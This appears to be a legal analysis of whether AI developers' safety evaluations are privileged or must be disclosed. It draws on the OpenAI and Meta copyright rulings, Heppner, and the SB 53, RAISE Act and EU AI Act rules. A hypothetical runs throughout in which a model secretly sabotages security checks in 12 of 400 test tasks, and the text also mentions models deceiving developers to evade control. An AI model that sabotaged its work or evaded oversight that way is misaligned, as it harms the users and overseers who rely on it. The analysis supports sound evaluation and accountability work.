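The longest dispute was over OpenAI's decision to delete two training datasets, a decision in which its lawyers had plainly taken part. Judge Sidney Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2026) recounts that an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from LibGen in 2018. The company made two datasets from them, Books1 and Books2, used these to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and deleted both in mid-2022. The authors suing OpenAI wanted to know why, and the company's answers changed over time.

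| Date | What OpenAI said or did |
|---|---|
| March and April 2024 | Its lawyers wrote that it had deleted the datasets because it was not using them |
| January 2025 | Michael Trinh, an in-house lawyer testifying for the company, said lawyers had taken part in the decision; OpenAI's counsel told him not to answer further questions about it |
| May 2025 | It argued that its reasons were privileged, but said it would not stop the authors from exploring non-use as a cause |
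| June 2025 | It withdrew the 2024 letters and filed versions that did not give non-use as a reason |
| July 2025 | On counsel's instruction, Trinh refused to answer questions about non-privileged facts; five days later OpenAI said it did not believe there were any non-privileged reasons |

On November 24, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over its 2022 communications with lawyers about LibGen and the reasons for the deletion. She also ordered in-house lawyers to testify. After privately reading a sample of the communications, she considered them "likely probative of willfulness", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). A court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement.

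Magistrate Judge Wang found that OpenAI had waived privilege in several ways. It had disclosed non-use as a reason and then kept changing its position, making "a moving target of its privilege assertions". She also thought OpenAI had put its good faith at issue by denying wilful infringement. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v OpenAI again* (2025) quotes her as saying that fairness required disclosure to prevent a "selective and potentially misleading presentation of evidence".

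OpenAI (2025) objected that "non-use" described when it had considered deleting the datasets, not why it had done so. It also argued that under Wang's rule, plaintiffs could force any defendant to give up its privilege by alleging bad faith and waiting for a denial. The first argument is strained, because OpenAI's lawyers had written that the deletion was "due to" non-use. The second is much stronger, because few defendants could defend themselves against an accusation of wilful wrongdoing without denying it.

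### What Stein's reversal left open

Stein set aside Wang's order on February 6, 2026. He held that the letters had not waived privilege, because the statement that OpenAI deleted the data "due to non-use" revealed no legal advice. Even a company's stated reason for its actions can therefore count as a fact rather than a privileged communication. *Privilege Preserved*, a commentary by the law firm Sterne Kessler, treats this as one of the ruling's main lessons.

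OpenAI's changes in position were harder to excuse. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reports that Stein said at a January hearing that "it's not a good look". In his ruling, he called the statement that there were no non-privileged reasons "inartful" and the July instruction to Trinh "improper". But he found that OpenAI had always claimed privilege for its communications with lawyers about the deletion, so it should not lose that privilege as a penalty. This was a closer question than the letters. District judges are supposed to give magistrates substantial deference on discovery, and another judge might have let Wang's finding stand.

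Stein also rejected her view of good faith. The authors suing OpenAI must prove that it acted wilfully, and OpenAI may deny this without claiming that it believed its conduct was legal. OpenAI would waive the privilege only if it relied on its lawyers' advice or offered evidence that it thought it was obeying the law.

To keep its lawyers' messages private, OpenAI had to promise not to present a good-faith defence, and its employees cannot testify that they believed the company's conduct was lawful. That defence, if successful, could have reduced damages to $200 per infringement. OpenAI can still argue that training on the books was fair use, and it can offer other facts to show that any infringement was not wilful.

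The authors can still ask about the facts of the deletion, but they cannot see the lawyers' advice about it. OpenAI has told them who downloaded the books, who took part in the decision, when the discussions happened and how staff removed the data. It has also produced copies of the datasets it recovered, although the authors say these are incomplete. Stein's ruling set aside only the November order, so it did not restore privilege for the employees' messages that Wang had ordered disclosed in October.

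Plaintiffs also depend on witnesses for facts. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Wang found that another OpenAI representative, Vinnie Monaco, had not prepared properly for his testimony. His answers and a pattern of objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning, as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). That finding did not concern privilege. She also ordered OpenAI to produce two collections of user logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, with identifying details removed. Logs on this scale let plaintiffs study what a model did without relying on the company's own analysis, much as server copies can in a data breach case.

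### Advice after the alleged crime

The authors had also invoked the crime-fraud exception. Wang rejected it because any discussion of deleting the books must have come after OpenAI acquired them, so it could not have furthered the alleged crime of downloading them. She also refused to treat the deletion as destruction of evidence merely because OpenAI faced "substantial legal uncertainty" at the time. Stein agreed with her on both points.

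The timing argument is incomplete because, under the test Stein quoted, the crime-fraud exception also covers communications meant to conceal a crime, and someone might delete pirated books for that purpose. Stein noted that OpenAI eventually gave the authors the copies it recovered, but that is weak evidence of its intent in 2022. A better reason for the ruling is that Wang had read some of the messages and did not find probable cause.

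Developers can also have innocent reasons to delete pirated books. In a separate case, Judge William Alsup faulted Anthropic for keeping such books permanently. Chat GPT Is Eating the World described developers' position as "Damned if you do, damned if you don't". A company in that position has good reason to consult its lawyers, and the privilege exists partly to protect such consultations.

Meta made a similar timing argument in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright suit by authors over the company's use of pirated books. The authors challenged Meta's redactions in one document from June 2024. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson read the document privately before issuing his *Discovery Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) on September 24.

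The authors alleged that Meta had distributed more than 40 terabytes of pirated material while downloading books from Anna's Archive, another pirate library, and that it had created the document afterward. Hixson held that the exception could not apply on those facts, because advice cannot further a crime that is already over. Neither his ruling nor Wang's helps a company that seeks advice while misconduct is continuing. A month later, a judge in Washington applied the exception to advice that Meta's researchers had received during their work on teenagers.

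Hixson was stricter about what counted as legal advice. The authors wanted him to find one primary purpose for the whole document, but he thought it was a collection of different entries, some of them messages to various people and others records of steps in carrying out a compliance policy. He upheld the redactions to entries by four lawyers. He rejected the redactions to entries by David McAneny, who was not a lawyer, even though McAneny had changed the status to "LEGAL_REVIEW". McAneny was only carrying out a business policy, and his entries neither gave nor requested legal advice.

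That reasoning could matter to developers that formally review new models. An employee who records that a model is awaiting legal review has not necessarily asked a lawyer anything. If the same employee asks in the next entry whether the company may lawfully release the model, that question is much more likely to be privileged.

None of these copyright rulings decided whether a safety evaluation is privileged. Judge Jed Rakoff's *Memorandum* (2026) did not decide it either, because it concerned a user's conversations rather than a developer's tests. It held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered a criminal defendant's written exchanges with an AI platform. A lawsuit over harm from a chatbot could raise the question more directly, because the plaintiffs would probably want the test results as evidence of what the developer knew.

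### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI has also hired a law firm to investigate its leadership. On November 17, 2023, its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, and all but one of the original directors left the board. On December 8 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened.

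One corporate lawyer said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023) that boards favour inquiries by law firms because privilege protects the problems the lawyers find from disclosure. It was then unclear whether WilmerHale would write a report.

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary, about five paragraphs long, of WilmerHale's review of Sam Altman's dismissal. The law firm had reviewed more than 30,000 documents, conducted dozens of interviews and briefed the board's special committee several times. It found that a "breakdown in trust" had led to the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, pointed out that the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust.

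The summary mentions briefings but no written report. The lawyers may have given their conclusions orally, as many do after data breaches, or they may have written a report that OpenAI kept private.

According to OpenAI's published summary of WilmerHale's findings, the board's decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". WilmerHale may well have been right, since it had interviewed the former directors. But the public cannot see the interviews or documents behind that conclusion, so it has to trust the firm's judgement and OpenAI's account of it.

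The review came up again when Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, sued over its conversion into a for-profit business. In July 2025 Hixson ordered OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's dismissal, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). Musk later asked the court to keep WilmerHale's findings out of the trial, arguing in part that they were subject to "selective privilege disclosures". That phrase, which is Musk's description, suggests that OpenAI had claimed privilege for some of the review and disclosed the rest.

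In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (March 2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California did not rule on that accusation. She allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the dismissal. She barred them from saying that a prominent law firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied, because the jury would then need a "mini-trial" on the investigation. She also saw no basis for admitting the press release that announced the results.

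## Would an AI developer's safety evaluations qualify for privilege?

If a developer uses a safety evaluation to decide whether to release a model, most of the evaluation's records would probably not be privileged, even if lawyers commissioned it. An evaluation that lawyers order for a particular lawsuit is more likely to be privileged. No court appears to have ruled on either situation, so these predictions are based on rulings about other documents, especially reports on data breaches.

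Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would sabotage the people it works for. Engineers write 400 tasks in which the model works as a software agent inside a simulated company. Each task gives the model a chance to do hidden damage, such as weakening a security check it is supposed to repair. The model does the damage in 12 tasks, or 3%.

The engineers keep the task set to use on the next model. They read the logs, which record every step the model took, to find out what happened in the 12 failures. Managers use the scores to compare this model with earlier ones. The engineers' report explains the failures and proposes changes to the model's training, so both the safety and training teams need it. The general counsel writes a memo on whether the company must tell anyone and whether it could be liable. The board sees a few slides with the score, the proposed changes and a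 recommendation to postpone the release. The board then decides what to do, and the company ran the test to inform that decision.

### The case for testing under privilege

Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke argue in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* that lawyers can often protect records of red teaming. All three worked at Luminos.Law, a firm of lawyers and data scientists. They point out that proper red teaming leaves "a considerable paper trail", which an opponent in a lawsuit could use to show that a developer knew of a flaw. Companies therefore have a reason to write less down, and privilege would weaken that reason.

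They think privilege would likely apply if lawyers direct the testing, the purpose is to get legal advice about complying with the law, and the company handles the results carefully. They add that "there are no guarantees".

The argument for privilege is most convincing when someone needs a lawyer to interpret what the model did, such as whether a chatbot's output is too similar to a copyrighted text or whether a hiring tool's bias breaks discrimination law. Eichen and colleagues concede that privilege is harder to claim for tests of general performance that don't concern a particular law. They also warn that routinely bringing lawyers into such tests may weaken the claim.

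A sabotage test looks more like a test of general performance, since people can see why weakening a security check is bad without a lawyer's help. *Legal red teaming* (Blair, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), a white paper from the law firm DLA Piper, translates general worries about AI into legal ones, treating safety as a matter of negligence or product liability. A sabotage test could then count as a test of the developer's liability to its customers. But the same translation would work for a car maker's crash tests. If every possible harm gave an evaluation a legal purpose, the primary-purpose test would exclude almost nothing.

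Eichen and colleagues recommend strengthening a privilege claim with a two-track approach like the one Target used after its data breach. Outside counsel would hire and direct a separate team to look for legal liability, under a contract that states this purpose. The team's report should connect its findings to specific legal consequences, and only employees who need it to deal with those consequences should read it. Eichen and colleagues think it is safest to show regulators and the public nothing from the legal testing, or as little as possible, because disclosing even a summary might waive privilege for the full report. Developers with a statutory duty to report may not have that option.

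DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming for retail companies*, an October 2025 brochure, advertises testing with "a strong argument for attorney-client privilege". The firm offers to find and fix a chatbot's problems "without creating a potentially problematic regulatory or litigation record". The firm can then run a final test for a public or regulatory report.

Both firms had a service to sell. Luminos.Law advertised its ability to test AI systems "under legal privilege", according to ZwillGen (2024), the firm that later acquired it. DLA Piper's *Your AI Legal Red Teaming Resource Center* also advertises "privileged" testing and lists foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products, in its coverage. Most of the clients DLA Piper describes were launching chatbots, such as a shopping assistant and tools for patients and doctors. Specific consumer and medical rules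 apply to those products, so privilege claims for testing them should be stronger than a developer's claim for a sabotage test.

DLA Piper's advice on how to test well makes its privilege argument harder to defend. The firm's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) recommends building red teaming into product design, repeating it on a regular schedule and budgeting for it as a necessary part of development. This is sensible because problems are cheaper to fix early, but a plaintiff could quote it to argue that red teaming is an ordinary part of making an AI product.

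A company that used some of its test results in court would also find it hard to keep the rest private. DLA Piper noted in 2025 that Colorado's AI Act gave companies a defence if they found a violation through red teaming and then fixed it. To use that defence, a company would have to show what its red team had found.

Eichen and colleagues wrote that no court had ruled directly on whether red teaming is privileged. The closest ruling since then is probably a magistrate judge's decision to treat OpenAI's spreadsheet of prompts and responses as a business document, even though lawyers had helped make it.

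### One test in three settings

The 400-task sabotage test could take place in any of three ways.

- **In-house test.** The safety team runs it because the company's published safety framework promises a sabotage test before every release. The team sends the general counsel a copy of the results.
- **Law-firm test.** The same engineers run the same 400 tasks, but under a contract with an outside law firm. The report goes to the law firm first, and then to the safety team and the board.
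- **Lawsuit test.** A customer has sued, claiming that an agent built on the model deliberately corrupted its accounts. The developer has already done its in-house test. Its trial lawyers hire outside engineers to write 400 new tasks that imitate the customer's system, and the results go only to those lawyers.

The table gives the likely outcome for each document under federal law, with the confidence level in brackets. It assumes that nobody expected a lawsuit over sabotage when the in-house and law-firm tests took place.

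| Test | Document | Attorney-client privilege | Work-product protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Logs | No (high) | No (high) |
| In-house | Engineers' report | No (high) | No (high) |
| In-house | Counsel's memo | Yes (high) | Probably not (medium) |
| In-house | Board slides | Only for any legal advice in them (high) | No (high) |
| Law-firm | Logs | Probably not (medium) | Probably not (medium) |
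| Law-firm | Engineers' report | Probably not, apart from any legal analysis (medium) | Probably not (medium) |
| Law-firm | Counsel's memo | Yes (high) | Probably not (medium) |
| Law-firm | Board slides | Only for any legal advice in them (medium) | Probably not (medium) |
| Lawsuit | Logs | Uncertain (low) | Yes, unless the customer shows substantial need (medium) |
| Lawsuit | Engineers' report | Perhaps, if it helps the lawyers advise (low) | Yes, unless the customer shows substantial need (medium) |
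| Lawsuit | Counsel's memo | Yes (high) | Yes, and very hard to overcome (high) |
| Lawsuit | Board slides | Yes, if they convey legal advice about the case (medium) | Yes, if someone made them for the case (medium) |

Counsel's memo is privileged in all three settings because it gives legal advice, whatever prompted the test. Plaintiffs who had the logs and the engineers' report would learn little more from the memo.

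Whether privilege applies is easiest to predict for the in-house test. The company publicly promised it as a safety measure, so the company can hardly claim later that the test's main purpose was legal advice, even if it sent the general counsel a copy.

### When the result decides a release

The developer's best argument for the law-firm test is that legal advice was one of its significant purposes. That was enough in the *KBR* case, even though regulations required the investigation, so the developer could argue that its own framework's requirement should not matter either. It could also cite a 2020 Second Circuit decision, described by Roth and Wexler in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, which held that privilege covered communications that included a consulting firm "essential in interpreting large quantities of data". The logs of 400 tasks are also a large quantity of data,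 and few lawyers could interpret them alone.

These arguments would probably fail because of how the company used the results. The board used the score to decide on the release, and engineers used the report to retrain the model. The company would have needed both even if no law firm had been involved. The same engineers ran the same tasks that its framework already called for, so only the contract was new. Courts have rejected privilege claims over similar arrangements after data breaches, including one in which lawyers took over an investigation without changing its scope. The law firm Clark Hill also lost, in a court that follows the *KBR* ruling, because its actual aim was to get its consultants' security advice.

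The outcome isn't certain. Suppose the general counsel had asked the law firm whether releasing the model would breach a contract with a particular customer, and the engineers had chosen tasks to answer that question. A judge who follows *KBR* might then protect the report, but a judge in California might not, because the Ninth Circuit has not adopted the *KBR* wording.

Running separate tests for the business and for the lawyers, as Eichen and colleagues suggest, would strengthen the company's claim to privilege but might hide very little. If the business test also uses the 400 tasks, plaintiffs can get the 3% failure rate from that test, and only the lawyers' analysis stays private.

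The company could hide more by weakening the business test. If that test used only 40 of the 400 tasks, drawn at random, it would miss all 12 failures about 28% of the time. The board would then have to decide on poor evidence or rely on the lawyers' results. If it relied on the lawyers' results, the company would have trouble claiming that they were produced for legal advice.

DLA Piper's plan of testing privately before a final public test raises a related problem. Suppose the first round finds 12 failures, the engineers retrain the model to fix them, and the final round on the same tasks finds none. The final score the company publishes is accurate, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would behave on unfamiliar tasks than readers might assume, because the engineers trained the model to pass the tasks in the test.

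A plaintiff would object that the company had published the good round and withheld the bad one. Eichen and colleagues warn that judges are more likely to find waiver when a company discloses only favourable information. The developer could reply that the final round was a separate business test, so publishing it revealed nothing privileged. That reply is reasonable if different people ran the two rounds for different reasons, but much weaker if the law firm planned both as parts of one process, as the brochure seems to describe.

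DLA Piper's plan is not necessarily dishonest. Companies fix many faults during development without announcing them, and customers benefit when a retailer stops its chatbot from misquoting prices. An early sign of sabotage is different because it may reveal a problem in the model that retraining has hidden rather than removed.

### A test for one lawsuit

The test run for the lawsuit has a better claim to work-product protection because the developer had already learned what it needed for the release. It would not have paid for 400 new tasks imitating one customer's accounts if that customer had not sued. Roth and Wexler note that a speculative lawsuit is not enough for this protection, but here the customer has already sued.

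Austin (2026), in *The Case that Will Rewrite AI Laws in Products Liability?*, reports that in February 2026 a San Francisco court ordered the coordination of twelve product liability cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous. Because the cases are in state court, California's privilege rules would apply to any tests OpenAI's lawyers order for the litigation.

The protection covers only the records of this test, which is much less than the law-firm arrangement is meant to cover. The earlier in-house results remain open to discovery. The customer can also obtain the logs and the factual parts of the report by showing substantial need. That is harder to show if the model is still publicly available, because the customer can hire its own engineers and run its own tasks. The customer's argument is much stronger if the developer has changed or withdrawn that version,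 because perhaps only the developer can then repeat the test. Even then, a judge might give the customer's experts access to the old model instead of the lawyers' logs.

The developer also has to decide whether it wants a jury to hear the result. If the outside engineers testify, they must disclose the basis for their opinions. A federal court in Connecticut read that duty broadly in November 2026, in the environmental case *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that an expert's team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose which documents she would read. The judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions and ordered their disclosure. By the same reasoning, an engineer who testifies that the model rarely commits sabotage would probably have to disclose the 400 tasks, and very likely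 the logs.

The developer would be in a harder position if the model sabotaged 40 of the 400 new tasks. The trial lawyers would not call the engineers as witnesses, and the customer might never learn of the test. But the company would know that its model was more dangerous than the in-house test had suggested. Privilege would not excuse it from a duty to warn other customers. If it used its lawyers' help to keep assuring them that the model was safe, it could lose the protection under the crime-fraud exception.

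The company could probably tell its own engineers about the 40 failures without losing work-product protection, since the Sixth Circuit protected FirstEnergy's investigation despite its business uses. Other courts examine more closely how a company uses a report, so a cautious trial lawyer might advise against telling the engineers. Following that advice would help protect the documents, but it could leave the failures unfixed for everyone using the model.

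### What employees must still answer

Eichen and colleagues write that an opponent can question employees about what a system can do, even if they learned it only from a privileged report. In the law-firm test, a plaintiff's lawyer could ask an engineer under oath whether the model had ever weakened a security check it was supposed to repair. The engineer would have to say yes, but could refuse to say what the law firm had asked about it or what the firm thought it meant for the company's liability.

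If the plaintiff's lawyer asks what the law firm's report said, the company can object because answering would reveal the contents of a communication. A question about how often the model sabotaged tasks is harder to classify. The answer, 12 times in 400, is a fact about the model, but the company might argue that this number exists only because its lawyers asked for it. A judge would probably still require an answer, since the model's behaviour is not a message to a lawyer, but no ruling on a safety evaluation settles this.

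Questioning employees is a poor substitute for reading the logs. An engineer may remember the score but not the details of 12 failures from two years earlier. A plaintiff's lawyer who doesn't know the test took place may not ask about it. The restrictions Eichen and colleagues recommend would also leave fewer people who know about the test. In the lawsuit test, perhaps only the trial lawyers and the outside engineers know the result, and federal rules largely shield those engineers from questions if they aren't going to testify at trial.

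### When AI agents run the test

AI agents can write an evaluation's tasks, run them and score the results. In DLA Piper's 2024 method, one model produced thousands of variations on prompts that lawyers had written, and another model, trained on the lawyers' scores, rated the answers from 1 to 5. By mid-2025 the firm was developing agents to write further prompts at its lawyers' direction. This raises the question of whether an agent can count as one of the experts whose help to a lawyer is privileged.

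The best-known ruling on chatbots and privilege is Judge Jed Rakoff's opinion in *United States v. Heppner* (2026). Bradley Heppner, an executive under investigation for fraud, used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports on his possible defence. His lawyers had not suggested this, but he later shared the reports with them. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home.

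Rakoff rejected attorney-client privilege because Claude is not a lawyer, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect and disclose what users typed, and because Heppner had not consulted Claude to obtain legal advice. He also rejected work-product protection, because Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the reports and the reports did not reflect their strategy. But he said that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have functioned like "a highly trained professional who may act as a lawyer's agent". DLA Piper (2026) notes that he did not decide this point, which matters to a firm whose agents test models at its lawyers' direction.

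Critics have found weaknesses in the opinion. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the privacy policy Rakoff cited allowed training on users' conversations only in certain cases, such as when a user agreed to it. Roth and Wexler argue that privilege depends on whether a conversation with an outsider was necessary for the lawyer's services, and has never depended on whether the lawyer or the client directed it. They also point out that the federal rules protect material that parties themselves prepare for litigation.

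This argument helps individuals like Heppner more than AI developers. If privilege does not require a lawyer's direction, such direction should not be enough to create it either. A developer would have to show that its lawyers needed the agents' work to advise it. For a release test, that would be about as hard to show whether people or agents ran it.

Several courts have since applied work-product protection more broadly than Rakoff did. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, describe four civil rulings, from Michigan, Colorado, Texas and New York, in which judges protected material people had prepared with AI. In three of them, the person had no lawyer. The Texas case, *Tate*, involved a company with lawyers. However, that ruling carries limited weight because it was a minute entry, a brief note in the court's record, according to Foley & Lardner's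 *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). Lee and colleagues call *Heppner* the "lone outlier", but Epstein Becker Green's *Powerful Tool but Not an Attorney* reports that a Massachusetts court also refused protection to someone who had a lawyer but used ChatGPT on his own initiative.

None of these rulings appears to decide what happens when a lawyer tells a client or an expert to use an AI system. The nearest decision is *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), in which OpenAI sought the other side's ChatGPT prompts and outputs. Baker Donelson's *A Legal Framework for the Discoverability of AI* describes it as a case about lawyers' own prompts as work product. That reading would help the trial lawyers in the lawsuit test if they wrote some of the 400 tasks themselves, because their choice of tasks could reveal how they saw the case. It would help less with thousands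 of variations that an agent produced, and less still with a log of what the model did.

Confidentiality should be a smaller problem for an AI developer than it was for Heppner. A developer can run its own agents on its own computers, so no outside company sees the results. Paul, Weiss expects confidentiality claims to be stronger for tools that work entirely inside a private network than for a public chatbot.

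The lawsuit test would need more care if the engineers based their tasks on files the customer had handed over in discovery. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a December 2026 ruling against a man Airbnb had sued over a trademark. He had let an AI agent read a folder of Airbnb's confidential files and argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his drive. The magistrate judge held that giving the agent access counted as submitting the files to it, and that the man had broken the court's confidentiality order by not first certifying the required safeguards. The ruling did not concern privilege, but a developer's trial lawyers could break a similar order by giving an agent the customer's accounts to imitate.

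## What must AI developers disclose even if lawyers ran the tests?

A company with a valid claim of privilege must still write any new document that a statute requires. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that make large AI developers report on their safety evaluations, and none of these laws exempts tests that lawyers ran. A developer that hired a law firm to run the 400-task sabotage test could therefore still have to tell the public or a regulator roughly how the model did. How much it would have to disclose depends mainly on why it ran the test and whether it released the model.

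### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall only on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds. Governor Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026, that brought the act close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*.

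The California and New York laws both require a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. Catastrophic risk covers only single incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

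When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of the assessments it made under its framework, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card, the document developers usually publish about a new model's abilities and risks.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
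| Test results for the public | Summaries | Summaries | Summaries in some cases, under a voluntary code |
| Test results for the regulator | Summaries of internal-use assessments | Summaries of internal-use assessments | Detailed documentation on request |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

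Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years. Neither SB 53 nor the amended New York law (State Senate bill *S. 8828*) lists privilege as a ground for redaction. A developer might argue that it redacts legal advice "to comply with" the law, but privilege permits clients to keep advice private without requiring them to.

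The omission probably makes little difference to legal advice. The general counsel's memo about the 12 failures could stay private, because the statutes require summaries of risk assessments, and courts do not readily assume that a legislature has abolished privilege without mentioning it. But if the developer has promised a sabotage test in its framework and the only one is in a law firm's report, it still has to summarise the result. It could say that the law firm's test was not part of the framework, but then it would have to run another test or risk a fine for breaking its own rules.

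This duty probably wouldn't cover the test that trial lawyers ordered for a customer's lawsuit, because nobody ran it under the framework. But both statutes also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the lawyers' test found 40 failures and the company kept citing the earlier 12, it might be breaking this rule, provided that sabotage of that kind could lead to a catastrophe. The statutes exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, but the company would have difficulty claiming that exemption when its own lawyers knew about the 40 failures.

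### When is a failure an incident?

A bad test result is not a reportable incident in either state. Developers must report harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The 12 failures happened inside such an evaluation. If the same model hid damage in its developer's real code, the developer might have to report it.

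The deadlines leave little time for a privileged investigation, and a company that waited for its law firm's findings could easily miss them. In California the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours can start before the developer is sure, once it knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) also shows this difference. Both states allow only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

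Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so a journalist cannot get them from the state. The exemption does not make the reports privileged, so a plaintiff could still ask the developer for its own copy in discovery.

Congress could override these state disclosure rules, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House draft from June, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also displace state AI laws. Neither appears to have become law by early December 2026.

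### Employees who report

An employee may know what a summary leaves out. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe there is a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, they may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, and the developer may not punish them or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. Late amendments narrowed the group who qualify, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law.

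SB 53's whistleblower rules do not mention privilege either. An engineer who ran the law-firm test could report that the model had sabotaged 12 tasks, since that is a fact about the model. Handing over the law firm's report would be riskier, because the privilege belongs to the company and an employee generally cannot waive it. The outside engineers in the lawsuit test do not work for the developer, so the rules may not protect them.

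New York's final law has no whistleblower section, although earlier drafts did, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Employees there must rely on the state's general labour law. In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but the Directive expressly leaves the rules on legal privilege unchanged.

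### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must evaluate such a model, including by adversarial testing (the Act's term for red teaming), document the tests and their results in detail, and give the documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. It must also report serious incidents. The developer must document adversarial testing even if a law firm runs it.

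A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply. Most large American developers signed it, though Meta refused. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five random logs from the sabotage test would include none of the 12 failures about 86% of the time. But the code also calls for any logs that materially affect the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for a larger sample.

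The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand the documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can fine a developer that refuses access or gives incomplete answers.

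Privilege is almost useless for hiding the results of an evaluation like this, because officials worried about sabotage could write 400 tasks of their own. But they would still lack the developer's records of earlier versions, which may have behaved worse.

### Would in-house lawyers' advice be safe in Brussels?

Articles 91 and 92 do not mention privilege, so a developer would have to rely on the EU's general case law, which protects companies less than American law does. In February 2003, Commission officials investigating a suspected cartel searched offices near Manchester belonging to Akzo Nobel, a Dutch chemicals company, and its subsidiary Akcros. They copied two emails between Akcros's general manager and an in-house lawyer at Akzo who belonged to the Dutch bar.

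The EU's Court of Justice held in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that a company's emails with its in-house lawyer were not privileged. Under the court's earlier case law, privilege covers only communications with an independent lawyer that relate to the client's rights of defence. The court reasoned that an in-house lawyer depends economically on the company and cannot be as independent as an outside lawyer, even if the same professional rules bind both. The earlier case law also covered only lawyers entitled to practise in Europe, so a San Francisco law firm's advice might not qualify either.

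*Akzo* concerned competition inquiries, and no court appears to have decided whether it applies to the AI Act. It probably would, because the ruling interprets a general principle of EU law and because in both fields the Commission demands information from companies that it can then fine. The best argument against this is that the court that decided *Akzo* has since put more weight on the right to private communications. In 2022 and 2024 it strongly protected legal advice generally, not only advice about a defence. But those cases were about outside lawyers and did not overrule *Akzo*.

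If it does carry over, the Commission might be able to demand the general counsel's memo, even though American courts would very likely protect it whichever way the developer ran the sabotage test. A developer that expected this could ask a European law firm for the advice instead. That would do little to protect the test report, because a lower court in the *Akzo* litigation held in 2007 that internal documents are protected only if a company prepared them exclusively to get an outside lawyer's advice. A report that a board also used to decide on a release would not qualify.

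### The FTC's demands

American regulators have to respect privilege, and a federal agency lost a dispute over it in *Upjohn*. But an agency can demand documents before anyone has sued, and it can ask for more than most plaintiffs can.

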